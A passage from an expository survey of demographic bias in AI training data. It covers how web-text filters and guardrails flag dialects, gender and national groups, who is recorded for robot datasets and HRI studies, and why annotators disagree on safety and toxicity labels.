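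Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that the word list cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%. The number of documents that a dialect detector classified as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. They also tested 16 newer filters on web text, and 13 gave this dialect lower average scores than mainstream white English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference text.

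The detector is a weak point because its developers built it on tweets. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts it selected and found features of the dialect in 45% of those with the lowest confidence scores but only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so the 37% figure partly measures the removal of such lists.

Keeping more of this text would not always help the people who speak the dialect. The native speakers found features of the dialect in some of the filtered C4 texts, but thought 51% of those texts were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. As its makers intended, the word list had also removed many texts that the annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a chatbot to produce.

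### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues extracted sentences that mention gender or national origin from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. They ran four filters on these sentences: the C4 word list, the Hatebase list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers while people use it: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, from a research project on safety tests. The table gives, for each group, the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

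| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 |
| Hatebase slur list | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 20.5 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 |

The large gaps are in the sexual word list and the guardrails, which also tend to flag the same sentences. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect, is about 0.50 between the word list and each of MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 between the list and Llama Guard. If the list removes a topic from the training data, a guardrail may therefore also flag it when someone asks the finished chatbot about it.

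Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated these percentages only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are not rates for web text in general. This restriction alone can create a gap between groups. Suppose the word list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about either group, while the other filters flag a further 21 about cisgender people but only 6 about transgender people. The list's share of the flagged sentences would then be 20 in 41, or 49%, for cisgender people and 20 in 26, or 77%, for transgender people, even though it flagged both groups at the same rate.

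The published figures don't quite fit that description either. If every sentence had set off at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. Whatever the base was, the word list flagged a far larger share of it than of ordinary web text. Stranisci and Hardmeier had earlier run the same list on all mentions of well-known people in five Common Crawl samples. It removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. Among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, the figures were 1.6% for men and 3.0% for women. The gap between women and men therefore also appears in unselected text. The earlier test had no separate category for transgender people, so it can't show whether the gap for them appears there too.

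The 2026 audit's most extreme figures are for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations scheme. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention the region and Qwen3Guard 98.7%, while Llama Guard flagged only 6.5% of those that mention Western Europe. Stranisci and colleagues give no cause, but the sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, compared with 8.1% for the Dolma classifier and 0.2% for the slur list. The most likely trigger is therefore sexual wording near the nationality, as on pornographic sites that sort women by country. A few such pages repeating the same phrases could produce these numbers, and the audit's confidence intervals for flag rates would not reveal this because they treat every sentence as separate evidence. The figures are therefore poor evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about Guatemala or Mexico.

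Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76 sentences, was that it contained practical information. They gave this reason for the wart sentence, and one student noted that people with the condition would lose health information if it were removed. Care work needs many similar sentences about skin, washing and continence.

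The 88.5% is not a general error rate, because the sample deliberately contained many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also had to consider the harm of removal as well as the harm of keeping, which may have made them more lenient. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but both said "keep" so often that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, and their kappa was only 0.46. Their judgements were unsettled, for example, on advertisements for sex work. The students cited the objectification of sex workers as a reason to remove 41 sentences, and the visibility of sex workers as a reason to keep 22.

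Filters also miss text that guardrails classify as unsafe. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. About two thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters was built to detect.

### What a quality classifier learns

Toxicity filters remove little text compared with quality classifiers. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the mentions of well-known people. A quality classifier with Wikipedia as its reference removed 11% to 17%, depending on the group, and one based on pages that Reddit users had recommended removed 33% to 45%. Both quality classifiers removed more mentions of men than of women. Neither was effective at removing abusive text. The Reddit-based classifier kept 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged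 as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, investigated what these classifiers select. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, gives a document the score

score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and in the crawl. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web. It scores 0.67. Another kind makes up only 0.5% of the reference set but 0.05% of the web, and scores 0.91. The classifier ranks the second kind higher, although the first is four times as common among the texts that the developer chose as good. What counts is being unlike the ordinary web.

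Nait Saada and colleagues then trained small language models on text filtered to different degrees. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. For two of the reference sets, however, models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the reference texts than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that the gain comes mainly from discarding bad pages, and they advise against using a classifier to select a very small "golden" subset.

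The classifiers learned some patterns unrelated to quality. Documents in one reference set, OpenOrca, were shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to score short documents higher. Changing the lengths in the reference set did not remove this preference, which disappeared only when the ordinary web pages in the classifier's training data were equally short. Such a filter could rank an old woman's long account of her life in a care home below a short list of tips because of length alone.

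Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's scores measure quality. When they scrambled the words of some documents, models trained on less scrambled collections mostly did better, even on the more scrambled ones. If the scores measured quality in the same sense, training on high-scoring text should also have improved predictions on low-scoring text. It did not, which suggests that the scores mostly track style or subject.

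A classifier's accuracy can also mislead its developers. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the making of an Arabic language model, reports that two quality classifiers were highly accurate on one test set, although they had not correctly identified a single high-quality text. This can happen when nearly all the test texts are poor, because a classifier that rejects everything is then almost always right.

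### Benefits and costs of filtering

The better science scores are one argument for filtering. Another is that models trained on filtered text produce less harmful output, which Stranisci and colleagues cite from Longpre and colleagues (2024). But in the same work, removing toxic text also lowered scores on general tests and made models worse at recognising toxic text. A model trained on few insults has little chance to learn what they look like, so a care-home robot that should notice when a visitor is abusing a resident needs training on some of the text that a toxicity filter removes.

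Developers can limit the damage by filtering lightly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, set the threshold of its quality classifier extremely low to remove only noise. For the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each language and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. This prevents one language from losing far more than another, but it also removes 5% of the documents in a language with little abuse. If 1% of the documents in a language were abusive, at least four fifths of those removed would be harmless.

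### Which languages the collections contain

Filters can only keep or remove text that a crawler has found, and English is heavily overrepresented in most large collections before filtering begins. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
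|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

By July 2026, English accounted for 40.6% of pages in Common Crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), which also warns that page counts are not word counts. English may be less common on the web itself. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. If that is roughly right, much of the imbalance comes from how the crawler finds pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to help correct this.

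Developers then add to the imbalance between languages. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had several open models write 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and counted the languages. They used the counts to estimate each model's training mixture. For Llama 2, whose developers had published its mixture, the estimated and published rankings of languages agreed well. The models they examined appear to have learned from a much higher proportion of English than Common Crawl contains. Llama 2's training text was about 90% English.

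For Japanese, Takase and Honda found that scores on general knowledge and mathematics rose with the total amount of training in any language, while knowledge of Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese text. A model trained mostly on English might therefore calculate a Japanese resident's medicine doses correctly but know little about the festivals she wants to talk about.

The source of a model's training text matters as well as the amount. In FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection, state media supply 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). The share in Russian is only 1.0%, because there is so much other Russian text.

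It is much harder to establish where the writers live. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to use web addresses to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and succeeded for 25.6%. Even those labels are weak evidence of where an author lives, since an Egyptian recipe in Arabic may be hosted on a French server under a ".com" address.

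### From the text to the trained model

A language's share of the text does not determine how well a model handles that language. Takase and Honda tested Gemma 3, a Google model, on the same mathematics problems in several languages. It solved 96.0% in English, 84.4% in Swahili and 75.6% in Japanese, although the web contains far more Japanese than Swahili. What a model learns in one language can carry over to another, and later training changes what it has learned. Document counts also don't reflect repetition in training. Olmo 3's developers, for example, repeated their highest-scoring pages.

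Deas and colleagues cite earlier research showing that finished models show prejudice against African American Language, but researchers cannot tell from a count of removed documents how much of that prejudice the filters caused. To find out, they would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the removed text and compare how they behave. The Common Pile's developers compared whole collections this way. Deas, Stranisci and their colleagues trained no language models for their audits, so readers cannot tell from their figures how differently a chatbot would talk about transgender people, or to speakers of African American Language, if developers put the removed text back.

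## Records of robot data collection: who is filmed and who takes part

Developers cannot easily collect robot movements from the web, so they have to record them. Some let robots run on their own, following a script or a learned policy, but much of the data comes from people who control a robot or film themselves at work. These workers are easier to trace than people who write web pages. Papers on robot datasets often give the number of buildings, tasks and operators, and in 2026 journalists interviewed some of the people who wear cameras to film their work.

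### University laboratories

Much of the openly available robot data comes from universities. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 robotics laboratories. The collection contains more than a million recorded movements, mostly picking things up and putting them down, by 22 types of robot. The researchers work at institutions in North America, Europe, East Asia and Australia.

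All those recordings come from only about 300 scenes, according to *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), a project to record in more places. Over 12 months, 50 people at 13 institutions remotely controlled identical robot arms with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset. They recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations, or 350 hours, in 564 scenes, an average of seven hours per person and 17 seconds per demonstration. A new scene could be another corner of the same kitchen, so the number of buildings, 52, is a better guide to variety. The recordings come from three continents, but only three universities in the author list are outside the United States: Montreal, Edinburgh and South Korea's KAIST.

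The operators chose their own scenes and listed possible tasks. Software then picked tasks from the list at random so that nobody could keep repeating the easy ones. The instructions described "teleoperator in camera view" as a common mistake to prevent. Keeping the operator out of view is sensible for teaching an arm to move objects, but it probably means that few recordings show a person near the arm, and a robot that hands cups to people needs such recordings.

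Developers still train models on DROID. *MolmoAct2* (2026) kept 74,604 of its successful recordings for a robot model, rewrote the instructions and cut stretches in which the robot was idle. The same filter might cut useful parts of recordings from a care home, such as the seconds in which the arm holds a cup still while a resident slowly reaches for it.

Operators also have personal styles, which a policy can copy. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends rotating tasks, watching for fatigue and using a range of operators. The number of people matters as well as the number of hours. About one person in ten is left-handed, so a random group of six has a 53% chance of including no left-hander, while a group of fifty has a 0.5% chance. The 3,000 human demonstrations in *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026) came from six people, of whom one was left-handed and one was a woman. The share of left-handers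 is about right, but data from one left-hander can't be used to separate that person's habits from those of left-handers in general.

### Company sites and workers with cameras

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot recorded one model of humanoid robot performing 217 staged tasks for its collection AgiBot World, according to *OSCAR* (2026), which describes an AI model trained on several such collections. The settings were a home, a shop, a factory, a restaurant and an office, but not a care home.

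Companies can film people without using a robot, so they can collect far more of this footage than recordings of robots. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes men handing out head cameras and smart glasses in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. Shoba Kirubakaran, who was packing aprons, said it was the third time she had been told to wear a camera. Nobody had told her that the film would train robots to do her job until the reporter did. She earns $90 a month, or a little under 40 cents an hour, working six days a week from about nine to six.

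Other workers sign up to be filmed. Devadasan (2026) reports in *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* that a 25-year-old in Chennai earns about 250 rupees ($3) an hour for filming household chores. The footage goes to Objectways, an Indian company that sells it to AI developers. Thousands of people in India now do this kind of work.

NPR visited Objectways in Karur, where one floor is set up like a three-bedroom house and a woman films herself chopping onions in the kitchen. Elsewhere in the company, young men with cameras on their heads hold robot-like claws and screw the lids of dozens of different bottles on and off, repeating this about 100 times.

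*Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that China's robotics industry is mobilising large numbers of people to collect data with sensors and head cameras. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, pays people to record everyday tasks. The San Francisco startup Memories.ai is opening a worldwide platform for such work, with a camera that weighs less than 45 grams and fits on the head, chest or wrist.

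Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours in the platform's first month of testing. That is nearly 3,000 times as much as DROID, and would take about 6,000 people each filming for 40 hours a week. But an hour of film is less useful for training a robot than an hour of teleoperation, because it contains no motor commands.

### Consent and coverage

Whether people agreed to be filmed is a separate question from whether the footage covers the right people and situations. If Kirubakaran's account is right, someone should have told her what the film was for. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, calls such filming "exploitation of labor". The footage may still be an excellent record of how people pack aprons. Conversely, a dataset of fifty well-informed volunteers in university laboratories could raise no concerns about consent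 but include nobody with a tremor.

Better consent sometimes makes coverage worse. Residents with advanced dementia may be unable to agree to filming, and a developer who therefore leaves them out will have no examples of how they reach for a cup. Shao notes that workers' cameras can also capture colleagues and passers-by, and in a care home they would capture residents constantly.

### A kitchen in one country and a robot in another

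Most of Objectways' clients for first-person film of household chores are in the United States. Suppose one of them trains a kitchen robot entirely on film from homes in southern India and sells it in Ohio. Several things could differ between the film and the new kitchen:

| Feature | Possible difference | Evidence of an effect on robots |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Counter height, position of the sink, open shelves or closed cupboards | Measured for varied scenes in general, not for these two countries |
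| Tools and dishes | Steel plates or ceramic ones | A data company employee's explanation |
| Hand use | Which hand holds the knife or passes food | Only plausible |
| Personal distance | How closely people pass each other at the stove | Only plausible |

The evidence on layout comes from Khazatsky and colleagues, who found that adding DROID to the training data improved policies by an average of 20% compared with adding earlier large datasets. They tested six tasks in four locations, including real households, but did not compare countries.

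The example of the plates comes from an Objectways employee, who told NPR that many Indians eat from stainless steel. A robot that learned to grip steel plates hard might drop one without harm, but the same grip could smash a ceramic plate. The explanation is reasonable, but a head camera does not record pressure, so a robot could learn to grip hard from film only indirectly, for example from how briskly the cook stacks the plates. Film of someone cooking alone contains no examples of personal distance.

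Objectways deals with the mismatch by also paying Americans to film their housework, which supplies examples that weighting could not.

Paid filming can also record in places that laboratories rarely reach. *OSCAR* points out that one person with a head camera can record in many real homes, because there is no robot to set up or move. EPIC-Kitchens, an older collection of head-camera film, covers unscripted cooking in 45 home kitchens in four cities. Memories.ai's chief executive told Shao that customers increasingly want a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles. Objectways' Indian clients want robots for tapping rubber trees and dusting solar panels in remote areas, tasks that few university laboratories could stage.

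This is a good argument for rooms and tasks, although the mock house in Karur adds hours of film without adding kitchens. It is weaker for people, since anyone paid to film a chore must be able to do it. But pay rates are low enough that a developer could afford to recruit people missing from the footage. At $3 an hour, a thousand hours of film by people over eighty would cost $3,000 in pay, and even $30,000 would be a small expense for a robotics company. Finding these people and obtaining proper consent would be harder than paying them.

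*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a planned open dataset in which care providers teach a robot realistic assistive tasks over several visits. The dataset will include the robot arm's movements, the care providers' speech, and video from both their own viewpoint and an external one.

### Who takes part in studies of robots

Video from a worker's head-mounted camera shows how to do a task, but not how the person being helped feels about it. Designers learn about these feelings from human–robot interaction studies, in which researchers record how people respond to a robot in person or on video. The results can guide choices such as how close a robot should come, so a narrow sample of participants can affect a robot's behaviour even if none of their data are used for training.

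*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviews 827 studies from the field's leading conference between 2006 and 2022. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the people who dominate samples in psychology. The table shows how many studies gave information on each trait and what they reported.

| Trait | Studies with information | What they reported |
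|---|---|---|
| Location | 259 | 203 of 272 locations were in Western countries, including 112 in the United States |
| Education | 270 | 239 had highly educated participants |
| Average age | 391 | The average was 24 or under in 134 |
| Disability | 150 | 39 described participants with a disability or a condition such as autism |

The review classed only 19 studies as having samples of older adults. Men and women took part in similar numbers. Twelve studies meant to help develop technology for disabled people described their participants as healthy, able-bodied or typically developing.

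To compare nationalities, Seaborn and colleagues divided each country's share of participants by its share of the world's population, so a ratio of 1 means proportional representation. The ratio was 14.95 for the United States and 0.1 for India, so an American was about 150 times as likely as an Indian to be among the participants. These figures come from just 68 studies that gave exact counts, and a few people can change them a great deal. Ireland had the highest ratio, 33.72, with 213 participants.

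Missing information is a problem throughout the review. More than half of the papers were at most four pages long, and these generally gave fewer details. A study that does not mention disability may still have included disabled people, so the count of 39 is a minimum. Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues have since developed a web form for describing such studies, because the field had no standard (*Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?*, 2025).

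Newer counts look similar for age. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026) reviewed 33 studies of social robots that used virtual or augmented reality. Of their 1,083 participants, 616 (57%) were university students and 42 (4%) were older adults. Studies were spread more evenly across countries in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in robots and other artificial agents. It counted 16 studies with American participants, 15 in Europe and 12 in Asia, but named no country in Africa or Latin America.

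Much of the skew in who takes part comes from how researchers recruit. For *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), researchers put up fliers on their campus and got usable data from 36 participants, whose average age was just under 23. All of them rated their experience with computers 7 on a scale of 1 to 7. Recruiting elsewhere can widen the age range but still leave countries unevenly represented. The 139 people in a museum experiment described in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) were aged 19 to 69, but 82% came from European countries.

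Some researchers deliberately choose a uniform sample. Each of the two experiments in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* used 30 engineering students of similar age and experience, so that differences between them would not obscure the effect of the robot's politeness. This is a sound way to test whether politeness affects engineering students, but it cannot show whether a ninety-year-old would react the same way.

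Small groups can also disappear during analysis. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) started with 1,027 people recruited online. The researchers left out the 19 from South America, seven from Australia and four from Asia because those groups were too small to analyse. They also grouped everyone aged 31 to 80 together. Both decisions make statistical sense, but the second means the results cannot show whether 75-year-olds see a robot's movements differently from 35-year-olds.

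Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that robots designed for a broad population often reflect assumptions about an "average" user, but they do not measure this. An average user based on the samples above would probably be a student.

Researchers do study robots with the people who need care, though on a smaller scale. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* found 33 studies from 16 countries, with the most from Canada and Australia, at five each. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* reviewed 16 studies of assistive robots, with a total of 284 older adults with dementia or milder impairment and 320 family members and other caregivers. If caregivers worry more about falls than the older adults do, a designer who gives every participant's opinion equal weight will build a more cautious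 robot than the older adults want.

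## Studies of annotators: why people label the same item differently

Annotators can label the same item differently without any of them being mistaken, just as caregivers and older adults can want different things from a robot. But some disagreements come from carelessness, misread instructions or tiredness. To separate these causes, researchers have asked annotators about their beliefs, collected about a hundred ratings of the same item, and used people's labels to infer which rules they follow.

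### Five causes of disagreement

Annotators could disagree for at least five reasons about whether "Oh, don't trouble yourself" refuses a robot's offer to carry a tray.

| Cause | What happened | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or carelessness | An annotator misclicked or did not read the reply | She changes the label on a second look, works far faster than others, or gives every item the same label |
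| Unclear instructions | The guidelines contain no rule for polite refusals | Annotators split on most items of this kind, and the split shrinks once the developer adds a rule |
| Ambiguous item | The transcript lacks the resident's tone of voice | Annotators say they are unsure, and converge when they hear the recording |
| Differing values or experience | An annotator grew up among people who decline every first offer | She repeats the label, can explain it, and people of similar background or beliefs tend to agree with her |
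| Passing state | An annotator is exhausted after hours of upsetting material | Her labels drift during the shift and return to normal after a rest |

Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) recommends better training and quality control when annotators misunderstand the task, and clearer wording when the policy is ambiguous. When annotators hold different values, the developer has to decide how to accommodate those differences.

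Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguous wording and differing values are hard to tell apart. A developer who adds the rule "a polite no is a refusal" clarifies the instructions but also overrules the annotators who hear a polite no as acceptance. If annotators then agree more often, they are following the rule but may still understand the scene differently.

### What agreement scores measure

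Cohen's kappa, the measure used in the 2026 audit of filters, corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two annotators, Ann and Ben, each judge 100 posts from an abusive web forum and 100 remarks from a care home. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept using the labels in the same proportions but assigned them at random.

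| | Forum posts | Care-home remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "offensive" | 40 | 2 |
| Only Ann says "offensive" | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben says "offensive" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "harmless" | 40 | 78 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 78.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Ann and Ben each call 12 of the 100 care-home remarks offensive. If they both labeled at random at that rate, they would both say "offensive" 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of the time and both say "harmless" 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the time, so they would agree on about 79% of the remarks. They actually agree on 80%, which is barely better than chance.

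Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels differ. Of the 200 labels for the care-home remarks, 24 are "offensive", so the expected disagreement is 21.2%. The observed disagreement is 20%, so alpha is 1 − 20/21.2, or 0.06. Alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing ratings and graded scales. On a graded scale, it can weight a gap of four points 16 times as heavily as a gap of one.

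Of the 22 care home remarks that Ann or Ben flagged, only 2 were flagged by both, so their labels are a poor guide to which remarks are offensive. We can't tell from the low agreement scores why they disagree. Ben may be clicking carelessly, or Ann may object to jokes about old age while Ben objects to staff calling residents "dear". If each repeats nearly all of their own labels on a second look, the low kappa reflects a difference between two stable standards.

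High agreement can also come from careless labeling. Two people who label everything harmless without reading it agree 100% of the time. Kappa is then undefined (0/0), but a developer who looked only at the percentage would think the labels were good.

### Beliefs and toxicity labels

The toxicity classifiers that remove web text learn from labelled comments, so it matters who labelled them. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American Language, and five contained swearwords that did not refer to any group. Participants also answered questions about their politics and their views on race, free speech and tradition.

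People who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. Part of the correlation is almost inevitable, because the scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists. People who deny it are likely to agree with one of the posts, which plays down racism against Black people, and so are unlikely to call it racist.

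For the posts in African American Language, the correlation between annotators' racist beliefs and their ratings of racism was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. No trait significantly predicted how offensive annotators found these posts.

Sap and colleagues then had 173 people rate 571 posts, collecting six ratings for each post. This time conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. But these posts could also contain swearwords and slurs, and the effect on ratings of racism was more than twice as large for posts with one slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The two studies are therefore good evidence that beliefs affect labels for prejudiced posts, but weaker evidence that they affect labels for the dialect itself.

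Black and white annotators gave similar ratings in the 15-post study. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 on average and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of the posts in the dialect did not differ detectably. A developer who balances a pool of annotators by race alone could therefore miss much of the variation that comes from beliefs.

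### A hundred judgements of each conversation

Developers typically collect three to five ratings per item, too few to tell whether the public is divided or one rater was careless. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe.

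Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 gave 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Some of the discarded ratings were surely noise, but the removal also changed the make-up of a carefully recruited pool. The researchers dropped 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latino raters. They say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

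A safety expert at the company also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the raters said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. Random slips are unlikely to explain this imbalance, because they mostly cancel out in a vote of about a hundred people. The experts help write the rating guidelines, and may have applied rules that the raters did not know or did not accept. Haste could also have contributed if many raters rushed, because clicking "no" 16 times labels a conversation as safe.

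Which group agrees most also depends on the agreement score used. Latino raters agreed with each other most by a standard reliability score, but white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. A correction for chance can cause such a reversal. If one group calls nearly everything safe, its members agree often, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

### Unstated rules and divisive texts

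Oesterling and colleagues used the same conversations to work out which rules each annotator was following. They listed features, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the chatbot changes the subject", and had a language model mark which were present in each conversation. A program then searched for short rules of the form "unsafe if features A and B are both present, or if C is" that reproduced each annotator's labels. Comparing these with rules fitted to the experts' labels showed where each annotator differed from the experts.

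They first tried the method on language models acting as annotators. They told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules revealed the difference. For five models without such instructions, the method predicted 71% to 83% of the labels on a set of conversations about drugs and weapons.

Some of the human annotators flagged conversations in which the user was abusive but the chatbot's reply was harmless. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the task, because the instructions were to judge only the reply. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

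Labels also differed between groups of raters. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which users might take as medical advice, raters with a college education tended to flag the reply, while those with at most a high-school education did not.

This is a promising way to find questions to investigate, but a fitted rule is weak evidence of what an annotator was thinking. With only 350 conversations and many possible features, very different rules can fit the same labels, and the tea example is a single conversation. The analysis also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some odd rules may reflect careless labeling. An annotator who flags a harmless reply to an abusive user may also have understood the task but believe that a chatbot should object to abuse.

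Some disagreement among annotators can be predicted from the text alone. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict how widely ratings would vary for offensive, hateful or toxic text. The correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45 across three datasets. It was highest for the dataset with about 11 ratings per text and lower for those with four or five, perhaps because so few ratings give only a rough measure of how much people disagree.

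Variance mixes up mild differences with outright opposition, so Zhang and Çöltekin also propose an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

The three terms are the shares of ratings at the bottom, top and middle of the scale. If five people call a text harmless and five call it very offensive, the index is 1. If three choose each end and four choose the middle, it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.36. Annotators split into two camps over one comment that criticised men who call their girlfriends derogatory names. Those who marked it offensive were probably reacting to the quoted words, and the others to the writer's intention.

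A developer could use such predictions to send divisive texts to more annotators, but the models often underestimated opposition for the most polarised texts, which need the extra annotators most.

### A proposal about raters' passing states

Beliefs are fairly stable, but the same person may judge differently after six hours of upsetting material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and are slow to give advice. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses a reward model.) The paper offers definitions, a mathematical model, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no measurements of raters. The evidence it cites for strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts. There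 is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

In this model, a small effect could matter. Nobody knows the real values, but if, for illustration, 20% of judgements come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift. A reward model that fitted the new preferences exactly would raise the comforting answer's score by 0.12 relative to the other answer's. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, as in the earlier example of the cup, reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of the comforting answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

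The most direct test would track each rater's choices as the rater sees more distressing material, which requires records that only companies hold. Outsiders can test whether finished chatbots are unusually quick to comfort people in distress, but a company may have designed its chatbot to do that, so a positive result would be weak evidence about the raters.

### One label or several

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that developers wrongly treat disagreement among annotators as noise, and that majority labels erase minority views. They screened 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept 346 about annotation, and grouped the findings by theme. One study they cite found that changing who was on a panel of annotators altered 14% of decisions about whether a text was toxic.

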